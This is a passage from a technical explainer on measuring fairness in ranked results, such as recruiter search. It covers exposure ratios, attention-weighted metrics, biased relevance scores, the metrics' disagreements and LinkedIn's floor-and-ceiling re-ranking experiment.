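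No ranking can meet the disparate treatment constraint on these scores. The men are about 40 times as relevant as the women, but three men can get at most 1.82 times the exposure of three women, which they get by always holding the first three places. The sorted list has a DTR of 0.04, which would normally mean that the ranking badly disadvantages the men. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from neither group, or from the more relevant one, which widens the range of possible exposure ratios.

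If a group's relevance is zero, DTR is undefined. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for individual documents that avoids the division. For each pair of documents, it multiplies each one's exposure by the other's relevance and compares the products, which are equal whenever the ratios of exposure to relevance are equal.

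### From probabilities to lists

The linear program returns probabilities, but each employer has to see an actual list. This is one optimal solution for the six applicants when exposure is proportional to relevance:

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.81 | 57% | 43% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.78 | 43% | 57% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 43% | 0 | 0 |
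| Woman, 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 43% | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57% | 43% |
| Woman, 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43% | 57% |

By the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem, any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of fixed orders. To find them, a program picks an order that uses only entries above zero, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtracts the weighted order from the matrix, and repeats until every entry is zero. Here it can start with the order that alternates between men and women and begins with a man, which gets a weight of 57%. The alternating order that begins with a woman gets the remaining 43%. For N candidates, the site needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 orders, which is 577 for a page of 25.

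For each search, the site then draws one of the orders according to its weight. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

They also tried the method on 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as relevance. The list sorted by relevance had no article from the smaller source in the top four places, and the demographic parity constraint moved that source's highest-ranked article to first or second place. The disparate treatment constraint changed almost nothing because the sorted list already nearly met it. Both examples are small and use known relevance scores, so they show that the method works as designed but not what it would do on a live site.

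Newer systems often train a model to produce fair random rankings instead of solving a linear program for each search. In Oosterhuis and colleagues' approach, the model scores every document and fills the ranking one place at a time, drawing at random from the remaining documents with weights based on their scores. Training estimates each document's exposure from a sample of these rankings and adjusts the scores to improve the chosen objective, which can be a fairness measure.

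### How DTR differs from a share of attention

If two groups are equally relevant, DTR has the same parity point as AWRF when AWRF uses the group's share of the list as its reference. This is because a group gets its proportional share of attention exactly when its members' average exposure equals everyone else's. If relevance differs, the parity points differ too. In list A from the earlier example, the women get 33% of the attention under the logarithmic curve, against a reference share of 40%. DTR is 1.36 if the groups are equally relevant. If the men's average relevance is 0.8 and the women's 0.6, DTR is 1.02, which makes the same list almost perfectly fair by this measure.

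AWRF also scores one list at a time, whereas DTR uses the exposure expected over all the lists a site might show. An outside auditor can estimate expected exposure by repeating a search many times, but she also needs relevance scores for the candidates, which few sites publish. Raj and Ekstrand add that DTR, unlike AWRF, works only with two groups and only when each candidate's group is known for certain.

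### When the relevance scores are biased

Singh and Joachims assume that the relevance scores are true, so DTR inherits any bias in them, like every merit-based measure. Suppose women and men suit employers equally well, with a true relevance of 0.80, but the model gives the women 0.64. A ranking that gives the women 20% less exposure than the men then has a DTR of 1 by the model's scores, but 1.25 by the true scores. If the site uses the linear program to repair its rankings, the program's target will be that 20% shortfall.

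Accurate predictions of relevance still reflect any bias among employers, because relevance is defined by how many employers find a candidate suitable. Singh and Joachims note that the men's advantage of 0.03 in relevance could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they do not address that bias.

Language models now supply many of these scores. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared how often models gave high scores to applicants of different races. It reports impact ratios, which divide one group's rate by the highest group's rate. The lowest ratio across races was about 0.77 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.67 for Llama 3.1-405B. The paper promotes its own scoring model, which did better, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. A low ratio alone also does not show whether the scores are biased or the applicants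 differ. But an auditor who put such scores into DTR would treat the whole gap as a difference in merit.

Missing judgments have a similar effect. Raj and Ekstrand say that candidates with unknown relevance are commonly counted as irrelevant, and they call this practice biased. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are relevant, but people have judged 80% of the men and only 40% of the women. The average recorded relevance is then 0.40 for men and 0.20 for women, and a ranking that gives men twice the exposure of women has a DTR of 1.

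### Learning relevance from clicks

Singh and Joachims reply that relevance can be learned from clicks without bias. The usual method divides the clicks on a candidate by the chance that a user saw her. Suppose a site runs a search 1,000 times, and every employer sees the first candidate but only 29% see the tenth. The first gets 500 clicks and the tenth gets 145. Dividing 145 by 0.29 gives 500, so the two are equally relevant, although the raw counts make the first look more than three times better.

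The correction removes the effect of position only if the viewing probabilities are right, and it doesn't remove the effect of users' prejudice. If some employers skip women whose profiles they have seen, the corrected score counts that as low relevance.

*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) tested whether click-based relevance can stand in for what candidates deserve. The equity-of-attention measure, which Biega helped develop, relies on relevance in the same way. The paper sets five conditions for relevance estimates: better items should get higher estimates; the estimates should settle as data accumulate; repeated training should give similar results; the ratio between two estimates should match the ratio between the true values; and unbiased estimates should be available for every item.

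They simulated clicks on three datasets of 50,000 items each and corrected the clicks for position. The estimates met the first three conditions and failed the last two on every dataset. For individual items, the rank correlation between estimated and true relevance was between 0.09 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. A measure that compares individuals by these estimates would mostly reflect errors in the estimates.

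The averages for groups were much closer to the truth. In the one dataset with real articles, the true ratio between the groups' relevance was 1.04 and the estimated ratio was 1.02. In one of the synthetic datasets, the ratio that corresponds to DTR was 2.18 with true relevance and 2.21 with the estimates. These results offer only limited reassurance, because the simulated users clicked according to relevance and position and had no prejudice against either group. When one group was smaller than the other, the estimated ratio was off by up to about 0.1 in either direction on one dataset, and at some group sizes the system looked fairer than it was.

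### Unequal uncertainty

Estimates can be right on average and still disadvantage a group if they are less certain for that group. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The model has a lot of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. If staff read applications in order of probability, they fill the class with majority students before reading any minority applications, although about 200 minority applicants are qualified.

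DTR does not detect this. The two groups have nearly the same average relevance, 0.099 and 0.10. In the sorted list, the minority applicants come after the 1,000 strong majority applicants but before the 9,000 weak ones. With logarithmic weights, their average exposure is slightly higher than the majority's, and DTR is about 0.91, a small advantage for the minority.

The logarithmic curve is clearly wrong for staff who read from the top and stop when the class is full. But even if the curve were right, exposure in proportion to merit would leave a large gap between qualified majority and minority applicants' chances of admission. To fill 500 places, the staff would read about 543 majority applications and admit 489 of those applicants, and read about 110 minority applications and admit 11. A qualified majority applicant would have a 49% chance of admission, and a qualified minority applicant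 would have a 5.5% chance.

Rastogi and Joachims propose that every prefix of the list should instead contain the same fraction of each group's qualified people, as far as the model can predict. Their algorithm fills each place with the best remaining candidate from whichever group keeps these fractions closest to equal. In the college example, about 42% of the qualified applicants in each group would get a place, but the staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 650.

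In simulations with about 30 candidates in each group, the gap between the groups' fractions was added up over all prefixes. When uncertainty differed most, the total was 15.41 for sorting by relevance, 9.23 for exposure in proportion to merit and 1.07 for the new method. The new method's low total is expected, because it was designed to minimise this gap. The total for exposure in proportion to merit shows that this method solves a different problem. The new method needs probabilities that are accurate for each group, and it assumes that the human reviewers are unbiased.

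### Order within a group

DTR averages a group's exposure and its relevance separately, so it does not depend on which member of the group gets which of its places. Suppose three men with relevance 0.5 hold places 1, 3 and 5, and three women with relevance 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 hold places 2, 4 and 6. DTR is 1.33, and it stays the same if the women's order is reversed. DIR multiplies each person's exposure by that person's relevance, so it rises from 1.15 to 1.57 when the order is reversed.

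The linear program avoids this if it treats each candidate as a group of one, which takes N − 1 constraints for N candidates. For the six applicants, it would give the most relevant man an exposure of 0.57 and the least relevant woman 0.53, instead of the 1.00 and 0.36 they get in the sorted list. This works for the disparate treatment constraint but not for the disparate impact constraint, because a person's expected clicks divided by their relevance equal their exposure. The disparate impact constraint would therefore require the same exposure for everyone, which in effect means a random order.

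### An unlucky draw

The constraints hold on average over many draws, so a single list can be lopsided. Suppose a site ranks all three men first for 53% of employers and all three women first for the other 47%. Its DTR is 1, the same as that of the alternating lists in the table of probabilities. The linear program would not choose the lopsided lists, because their DCG is about 0.1% lower, but an auditor who computes only DTR can't distinguish the two systems.

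The difference between equal chances and equal outcomes matters most when there is only one draw. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, compare an online shop, which ranks the same products many times, with an employer filling one job. If two equally good candidates compete for the job, a coin toss gives them the same chance, but only one gets it. Over many tosses, both would win about equally often. Nobody can check from a single decision whether the employer tossed a coin. Singh, Kempe and Joachims still prefer a random choice to a rule that only looks objective, such as picking a grade average of 3.91 over one of 3.90.

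Other researchers restrict the lists that the site may draw. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) draws at random only from rankings in which each group's number of places in the top k stays within set limits. The method needs an order but not relevance scores, so biased scores do less damage. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) adds a guarantee for individuals and notes that in recruiting the law may require every list to be fair to groups. For the six applicants, a rule that the first two places must go to one man and one woman would exclude both lopsided lists and keep the alternating ones.

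### When fair exposure harms an individual

Candidates want exposure because it can lead to jobs or bookings. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, point out that a site could show men to employers with high-paying jobs and women to employers with low-paying ones, and still give both groups exposure in exact proportion to their merit. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes a related objection that, on services that match people with each other, fair exposure keeps users only if it happens to be the amount they need to stay.

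Saito and Joachims show with a small example that exposure in proportion to merit can leave someone worse off than a random order. Their example has two users and two items, which could be two employers and two candidates. The first employer rates candidate X at 0.8 and candidate Y at 0.3, and the second rates them at 0.5 and 0.4. Each employer looks only at the top-ranked candidate. X's total merit is 1.3 and Y's is 0.7, so proportional exposure gives X 1.3 of the two first places and Y 0.7.

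The most useful way to do this is to show X to the first employer every time and to the second 30% of the time. Y is then visible only to the second employer, the other 70% of the time. The table gives each candidate's impact, the expected number of employers who see the candidate and find them relevant.

| Ranking | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
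| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Fair division | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Y's impact is 0.28 under the merit rule, but it would be 0.35 under a random order and 0.42 with X's places. The paper proves that this harm can grow with the size of the market. In the worst case, the ratio of an item's impact to its impact under a random order is inversely proportional to the number of items.

Saito and Joachims also object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than, for example, to merit squared. With squared scores, the three men in the job example would be entitled to 8% more exposure than the women instead of 4%.

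Their alternative comes from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share out limited goods. It requires that no item would gain more impact from another item's places than from its own, and that no item does worse than under a random order. To find such a ranking, the site maximises the product of all the impacts instead of their sum. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the method avoids leaving any item out. In the example, it shows X to the first employer and Y to the second, which satisfies both requirements.

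In a simulated market with 100 users, 50 items and five visible places, where a few items were very popular, sorting by relevance left 80% of the items more than 10% worse off than a random order. Exposure in proportion to merit did the same to 40%. Fair division did this to none of them, but its rankings were less useful to users. An adjusted version of fair division reduced how much items would gain from taking others' places by more than 40% compared with the merit rule, and lowered usefulness by at most about 4%.

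The guarantees are exact only when users look at a single place. When users look at more places, the guarantees hold approximately if each item has several others much like it. Fair division still needs relevance scores. It did well in the simulation when the scores contained random errors, but those errors favoured no group, so the test doesn't show what happens when the scores are biased.

### Fairness when merit is uncertain

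Singh and colleagues trace the problem to an earlier step, treating a score as if it were merit. If one applicant has a grade average of 3.9 and another 3.8, the first is only slightly more likely to be the better employee, and always ranking her first overstates the evidence. They propose estimating a probability distribution over everyone's merit from the evidence. The rankings are fair if, for every k, each person appears in the top k at least as often as she is likely to belong there. Someone with a 30% chance of being among the best four should be in the first four places in at least 30% of the rankings.

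Thompson sampling achieves this. For each list, the site draws a possible merit for every candidate from the distribution and sorts by the drawn values. A site that wants a more useful ranking can provide only a fraction φ of the guarantee. With φ = 0.8, the same person must be in the first four places in at least 24% of the lists. This definition depends only on the order of the merits, so squaring them changes nothing and the objection about scale doesn't apply.

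Strict fairness of this kind can make recommendations much worse. In one of the paper's examples, a job portal recommends a single person. One majority candidate has a known merit of 1. One of n minority candidates is slightly better and the others are unsuitable, but the portal has no data on which is which. The rule gives each minority candidate a 1/n chance and the majority candidate none. With 100 minority candidates, the portal would recommend a suitable person 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues regard this as an incentive for the portal to learn more about the minority candidates, because with full information the fair choice and the best choice are the same. Until it does, though, the harm falls on employers and the known good candidate.

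Making rankings fairer reduced their usefulness only slightly in the paper's experiments, which used movie ratings and a live system that recommended papers to attendees of a 2020 conference. Half of the system's users got fairer rankings, and their engagement fell little. Recommending a paper has much lower stakes than recommending a person for a job, since a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes of the reader's time.

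The distribution over merit can also be biased, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking based on it would then be unfair. They argue that the distribution at least makes assumptions about merit explicit. For example, an admissions officer who believes that tutoring inflates wealthy applicants' test scores could subtract points from those scores. Singh and colleagues would rather she state how likely each level of ability is, given an applicant's score and family wealth. Other people can then examine and dispute that estimate, which is harder when the assumption is hidden in the ranking formula.

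## Why the measures disagree about the same rankings

Skew, NDKL, AWRF and DTR can order the same rankings differently by fairness. The table ranks the three first pages from the earlier example, using a 40% reference share for women and, for DTR, equal relevance for all ten candidates.

| Measure | Fairest | Second | Least fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's skew at 5 | A (0) | C (−0.69) | B (minus infinity) |
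| NDKL | A (0.19) | C (0.24) | B (0.39) |
| AWRF, geometric curve, stopping rate 0.1 | A (0.04) | C (0.05) | B (0.12) |
| AWRF, logarithmic curve | C (0.02) | A (0.07) | B (0.13) |
| DTR, logarithmic curve | C (0.92) | A (1.36) | B (1.78) |

List B is the least fair by every measure, but whether A or C is fairer depends on the measure. A company choosing between two ranking systems can therefore reach a different decision if it uses a different measure.

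### Real systems, scored several ways

Raj and Ekstrand tested how often this happens outside textbook examples. Their 2020 preprint covers book recommendations on GoodReads, a site where people record and rate books, and scholarly article searches from TREC, an evaluation series in which research teams run their own systems on the same task. In the re-ranking tasks, the teams reordered a given list, and in the retrieval task, they found the articles themselves.

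| Task | Systems | Requests | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodReads recommendations | 4 | 5,000 readers | Female authors and others |
| TREC 2019, re-ranking | 14 | 500 searches | Economic development of the authors' countries |
| TREC 2020, re-ranking | 23 | 195 searches | The same |
| TREC 2020, retrieval | 5 | 189 searches | The same |

They sorted the systems by each measure and compared the orders with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the table of three lists, NDKL and AWRF with the logarithmic curve agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 0.33.

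The measures often ordered the systems differently, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. AWRF with an equal split as its reference agreed most consistently with expected exposure loss, a merit-based measure. Their correlation was positive in all four experiments and fairly high in three.

The GoodReads result is weak evidence either way because it compares only four recommenders. Four systems have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated measures would reach a tau of 0.67 or more by chance about one time in six. The re-ranking tasks, with 14 and 23 systems, are a better test.

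Some of the disagreement arises because the measures compare rankings with different target distributions. One version of AWRF used the make-up of the GoodReads dataset, in which women wrote about 8% of the books, and another used an equal split. A recommender that gives female authors 10% of the attention is therefore nearly at parity with the dataset but far from an equal split. Two other measures in the comparison also give their best scores when the groups get equal exposure, whatever their size.

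Missing data caused further problems. Raj and Ekstrand left out Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures because a list with fewer than ten labelled items counts as perfectly fair under them. For the measures that use merit, Raj and Ekstrand treated five books per reader as relevant. If 30% of the books people read are by women, about 17% of readers would have no book by a woman among their five, and DTR would be undefined for each of those readers.

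In the published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), Raj and Ekstrand again found no clear agreement between the measures. This time they used smoothed logarithms of the ratio measures. The most consistent pair was now AWRF and the score they had made from the *FA\*IR* test, which suggests that agreement between measures depends partly on the details of the experiment.

They also varied the settings one at a time. List length made no difference on the TREC data, but it affected the ratio measures and the *FA\*IR* score on other data. The stopping rate affected almost every measure. The logarithm of DIR was the most sensitive, and it also changed a lot with the choice of attention curve. For a single ranking they recommend AWRF, since it handles several groups and uncertain labels and lets the auditor choose the curve.

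Newer work on recommenders raises similar concerns. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, writes that researchers often adopt a measure without knowing which lists get its best and worst scores, or even what range of scores it can give. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* adds that comparing methods using one measure at one setting doesn't show whether they would keep the same order at another setting. Neither repeats Raj and Ekstrand's experiment.

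Human judgment doesn't resolve the disagreement either. *Balancing Act* (2024) compared NDKL and another measure, ARP, with more than 170,000 choices that 224 participants made between rankings of 20 or 100 candidates. People interpreted the two measures differently, and their sense of which list was fairer sometimes contradicted the score.

### When the measures do agree

A mathematical result seems to contradict these experiments. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, proved that several measures have the same minimum and that improving one improves the others. The measures are Yang and Stoyanovich's three prefix measures, a comparison of the groups' average exposure, and a pairwise measure, which takes every pair of a woman and a man and counts how often the woman ranks higher. (For the pairwise measure, the second half of the claim rests on simulations.)

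The proof assumes that the chance of finding a member of a group never rises from one place to the next if the group is favoured, and never falls if it is disfavoured. List B fits this assumption, with men at the top and women at the bottom, and it ranks last on all the measures. List C breaks it, with a woman first, then six men, then three women, so measures that emphasise different depths give different answers. *Ranking for Decision Making*, Kuhlman's dissertation, reports that the choice of measure changes the result once the assumption is relaxed.

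Auditors who have many rankings can test the assumption. They compute how often the group appears at each place, fit the closest steadily rising or falling curve, and check whether the data differ significantly from it. Kuhlman and colleagues tried this on about 90 experts' weekly rankings of the top ten American football quarterbacks over 15 weeks, with the league's two conferences as the groups. The data passed the test in ten of the 15 weeks. A pass means only that the test found no clear departure from a steady pattern, and small samples make a pass more likely.

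Skew keeps falling as a group loses places, whereas the other measures in the proof reach their minimum at parity. A program set to minimise women's skew would therefore remove women from the page. Minimising the absolute value of skew avoids this, but the absolute value doesn't show which group is ahead.

### Testing measures against properties

Schumacher and colleagues listed thirteen properties that a group fairness measure might have and checked eleven measures against them using proofs and simulations. The eleven include AWRF, DTR, DIR, a pairwise measure and the prefix measure from which NDKL derives, but not skew. Most measures have only some of the properties. DTR has six, and AWRF has one, which is that its scores stay within fixed limits.

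Schumacher and colleagues say that a measure can suit a task without having every property, so these counts are not grades. Several of AWRF's failures occur because they computed it as a distance between two sets of shares, and a distance has no sign. With the logarithmic curve, list B has an AWRF of 0.13 and a page with the four women in the first four places has 0.16. The scores don't show that list B harms women and the other page favours them.

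For the same reason, moving a woman up can make the score worse. In list C, women already have 41.9% of the attention under the logarithmic curve. If the woman in eighth place swaps with the man in seventh, women's share rises to 42.3% and AWRF rises from 0.019 to 0.023. This is a failure if the measure is supposed to track how well women do, but it is correct for a measure of distance from parity.

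AWRF also fails a property that requires a swap near the top to change the score more than the same swap lower down. In the counterexample, six candidates alternate between men and women, with a man first, and the reference share for women is 44%. Women get 42.9% of the attention, which is 1.1 points too low. Swapping places 3 and 4 raises their share to 45.0%, which is 1.0 point too high, so the distance from the reference hardly changes. Swapping places 5 and 6 raises it only to 43.8%, but that cuts the distance to 0.2 points.

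With two groups, an auditor can avoid these problems by reporting women's share of attention minus their reference share, keeping the sign to show the direction of the gap. Under a curve like the logarithmic one, this difference rises whenever a woman moves up past a man, and it changes most for swaps at the top. It also averages zero over random orders of the whole pool. With more than two groups, the auditor needs one number for each.

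### Ratios without a ceiling

DTR and the other exposure measures show which group is ahead and respond more to swaps near the top, but their ratios have no upper limit. Suppose a pool is half women and half men, all equally relevant, and a site shows ten people with the only man in last place. With the logarithmic curve, women get about 15 times the exposure of men. If the page shows 100 people and the only man is last, women get about 138 times the exposure. If the page has no men, the ratio is infinite.

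A few such searches can dominate an average. Raj and Ekstrand take the logarithm of the ratio, which puts either group's advantage on the same scale and shrinks the extremes but doesn't remove them. The plain difference between the groups' average exposures stays between −1 and 1 with the logarithmic curve, and it is the only exposure measure among the eleven with fixed limits.

The same unfairness can also get a different score in a longer list. If a list has equally large and equally relevant groups of men and women, and every man ranks above every woman, DTR is 1.85 for ten people, 1.60 for 100 and 1.34 for 1,000. AWRF is 0.15, 0.12 and 0.07 for the same lists. The longer lists score as fairer on both measures, even though the ordering is as unequal as possible in all three.

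Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the slow fall of the logarithmic curve is why AWRF drops as lists get longer. With a geometric curve and a stopping rate of 0.1, AWRF instead rises from 0.13 for ten people to 0.49 for 100, because hardly anyone reads the second half of the longer list. Either way, scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The pairwise measure avoids this because it is −1 whenever all the women rank below all the men, whatever the length of the list or the sizes of the groups. But it counts a swap between places 1 and 2 the same as a swap between places 99 and 100. It also requires a ranking of the whole pool, so it does not work for a search that returns only some of the candidates.

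### Changing the relevance scale

DTR divides exposure by average relevance, so its value depends on where the relevance scale starts. Suppose reviewers rate candidates from 0 to 4, and the men in list A average 1.0 and the women 0.6. With the logarithmic curve, men get 1.36 times the women's average exposure, and DTR is 0.82, which indicates that the list favours women. If the company renumbers the scale from 1 to 5 but keeps the same candidates in the same order, the averages become 2.0 and 1.6 and DTR becomes 1.09, which indicates that the list favours men.

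Schumacher and colleagues took five queries from a TREC task about which Wikipedia articles need editing and added a constant between −0.09 and 5 to every relevance score. DTR, DIR and the versions that subtract instead of dividing all changed. For two of the five queries, the result switched from favoring one group to favoring the other. The measures were most sensitive when relevance was close to zero.

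Multiplying every score by the same number leaves DTR unchanged, so percentages and fractions give the same result. Standardised scores, which many machine-learning systems use, make DTR meaningless. They average zero over all candidates, so unless both groups have the same average score, one group's average is negative and DTR is negative.

Relevance expressed as a probability avoids this problem because its zero has a fixed meaning. If relevance is the share of employers who would find a candidate suitable, as in Singh and Joachims' definition, nobody has a reason to add a constant. The problem arises with star ratings, model scores and anything a company has rescaled for convenience. An auditor who uses DTR should therefore report the relevance scale and check whether adding a constant to the scores changes the verdict.

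### A small group at the bottom

The most serious failure affects small minorities. The next table compares the two extreme orders of 100 equally relevant candidates, ten of them women. AWRF and DTR use the logarithmic curve.

| Measure | Ten women last | Ten women first |
|---|---|---|
| AWRF | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| NDKL | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| DTR | 1.42 | 0.40 |
| Women's skew at 25 | minus infinity | +1.39 |
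| Pairwise measure | −1 | +1 |

A random order would put all ten women in the last ten places about once in 17 trillion tries, but AWRF scores that list at 0.03, closer to parity than list A, whose four women are spread through the page. Under this reference the women's share is only 10% of the attention, so they cannot lose more than that, and they still get 7.2% at the bottom because the logarithmic curve falls slowly. The list with the women first gets a much worse score because a small group can gain far more attention than it can lose.

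DTR correctly shows that the ranking favors men but understates by how much. When the ten women come last, DTR is 1.42, so men get 42% more exposure on average. When ten men come first in a pool with 90 women, men get 2.5 times the women's average exposure, so a minority's worst case looks milder than a majority's.

Schumacher and colleagues found this pattern for all the measures they tested on groups of different sizes, except one of Yang and Stoyanovich's prefix measures. They warn against relying on such scores where a minority already faces discrimination. In simulations with a 20% minority, Kuhlman and colleagues found that most measures scored its total disadvantage at around 0.5, where 1 is the most unfair result. They recommend the pairwise measure for this situation. The shuffling test described for AWRF also works here if the auditor counts only gaps in the same direction.

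### Skew under the same tests

Skew shows whether each group is over- or underrepresented in the top k, but it has no lower limit, so its scores are not symmetric around parity. The length of the list doesn't affect skew as long as k and the reference share stay the same. For example, if all the men rank above all the women, women's skew at 5 is minus infinity whether the list has 10, 100 or 1,000 people.

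Skew at k doesn't depend on the order within the top k, so a swap changes it only if it crosses the cut-off. Swapping the woman in tenth place of list A with a man in eleventh lowers women's skew at 10 from 0 to −0.29, while swapping her with the man in first place leaves it unchanged.

Skew over the whole page also scores several women at the bottom higher than one woman at the top, whatever the page's length. Schumacher and colleagues argue that one woman at the top should count for more in a short list and several at the bottom should count for more in a long one. Exposure with the logarithmic curve behaves this way. On a page of four, one woman in first place gets 39% of the attention, and two women in the last two places get 36%. On a page of six, one woman in first place gets 30%, and three women in the last three places get 36%. With a steep geometric curve, at a stopping rate of 0.5,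 the woman in first place gets more attention than everyone below her combined, however long the list is.

Much of the disagreement between skew and exposure measures arises because one ranking can include more women while another places a woman higher. Which matters more depends on how far the reader reads. A recruiter who reads all six profiles sees three women on one page and one on the other, but a recruiter who reads only the first profile sees a woman only on the page with fewer women.

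### The four measures side by side

| | Skew at k | NDKL | AWRF | DTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does a group have its reference share of the first k places? | How far do group shares stray from the reference over all prefixes? | How far do shares of attention stray from the reference shares? | Do two groups get exposure in proportion to their average relevance? |
| Data needed | Group labels for the top k, reference share | Group labels for the whole list, reference shares | Labels or label probabilities, reference shares, attention curve | Certain labels for two groups, attention curve, relevance scores on a meaningful scale |
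| Shows which group loses | Yes | No | Only if the auditor reports signed gaps | Yes |
| Effect of order | None within the top k | Strongest in the first few places | Depends on the curve | Depends on the curve |
| Group with nobody on the list | Minus infinity | Finite score | Finite score, or perfect parity if the list supplies the reference | Zero or infinite |
| Small minority placed last | Clear warning, but chance alone can also leave a small group out of the top k | Looks nearly fair | Looks nearly fair with a slow curve | Right direction, but looks milder than for a majority |

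## Using the measures in hiring systems

LinkedIn's recruiter search is the best-documented use of these measures in a live hiring product. The company published its rule, its algorithm and the results of a large experiment, and outside researchers have since audited the product.

### The floor and ceiling rule

LinkedIn's models score members who match a search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Such scores can favour one gender for reasons that have little to do with skill. LinkedIn's matching algorithms once ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), the algorithms referred more men than women because men often look for new jobs more aggressively.

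The correction comes after the scoring. Geyik and colleagues combine the rounding-down rule described earlier with an upper limit. For every prefix of i places and every group with reference share p,

⌊p × i⌋ ≤ people from the group in the first i places ≤ ⌈p × i⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. The lower limit is the floor and the upper limit is the ceiling. The table shows both for women with a reference share of 40%, along with the number of women in two of the earlier lists.

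| Length of the prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| List A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| List B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

DetGreedy, the algorithm that LinkedIn deployed, fills the list from the top. For each place, it checks whether any group would fall below its floor without that place. If so, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. If not, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its ceiling. Candidates within a group stay in order of score.

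Suppose all six men score higher than all four women, so that sorting by score gives list B. DetGreedy puts men in the first two places. At third place the floor for women rises to one, so the highest-scoring woman goes there, and a man takes fourth. Continuing this way through tenth place produces list A.

List A meets the rule with exactly as many women as the floor requires at every prefix, but they get only 36% of the attention under the geometric curve with a stopping rate of 0.1. If the women had the higher scores instead, DetGreedy would put them in places 1, 3, 6 and 8, and they would get 44%. Both lists are at parity by skew at 10. The rule limits the damage that biased scores can do, but the scores still determine whether a group ends up at the top or bottom of the permitted range.

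### Four or more groups

DetGreedy always meets the floors when there are two or three groups with enough candidates in each, but it can fail with four or more. Suppose the reference shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two highest-scoring candidates are one from each small group. DetGreedy gives them the first two places, which their ceilings allow. Each large group should have at least one person in the first three places, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, but only one place is left, so one large group misses its floor. The same happens in the first five places, where each large group should have at least two people.

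This can't happen with three groups. Two groups can reach their floors together with one place left only if the other groups hold, in total, at least one full place more than their share. With three groups there is only one other group, and its ceiling keeps it from being that far over. Two other groups can be that far over in total, as in the example, where each small group holds one place against a share of 0.3.

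Geyik and colleagues offer three alternatives. DetCons favours the group whose floor will rise soonest, so in the example it gives the first four places to the large groups. DetRelaxed does the same but gives the score more weight when groups are nearly tied. DetConstSort adds people as their groups' floors rise, then moves high scorers up as far as the other floors permit. It is the only one of the four algorithms that the paper proves will meet the floors for any number of groups.

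LinkedIn's researchers compared the algorithms in simulations with two to ten groups, running a million ranking tasks for each number of groups. Only DetGreedy sometimes included fewer candidates from a group than the required minimum, and it did so more often as the number of groups grew. It also kept the lists closest to score order. But the researchers drew every group's scores from the same distribution, so the simulations do not show how far re-ranking would move the lists from score order when the scores favour one group. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and reliable for gender. A company using it for nine combinations of gender and age would have no guarantee of meeting every group's minimum.

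### The 2018 experiment

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn randomly assigned half of its recruiter-search users to see re-ranked results and the other half to see results ordered by score. The experiment covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters, and the reference group for each search was the members who matched it.

| Result | Order of score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that meet the floors | 33% | 95% |
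| Average MinSkew at 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | no significant change |
| Messages that candidates accepted | baseline | no significant change |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its reference share of the first 100 places. After re-ranking, it had about 99%. Geyik and colleagues report similar improvements for the first 25 and 50 places.

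The 33% for lists in order of score is surprisingly high, since a ranker that ignores gender would meet the floors on only one in 32 pages of ten if the pool were evenly split. Many searches probably returned few people, or people almost all of one gender, which makes the floors easy to meet. The average is therefore a poor guide to searches with a mixed pool. In the 5% of re-ranked searches that still broke the floors, the system may have run out of candidates of one gender.

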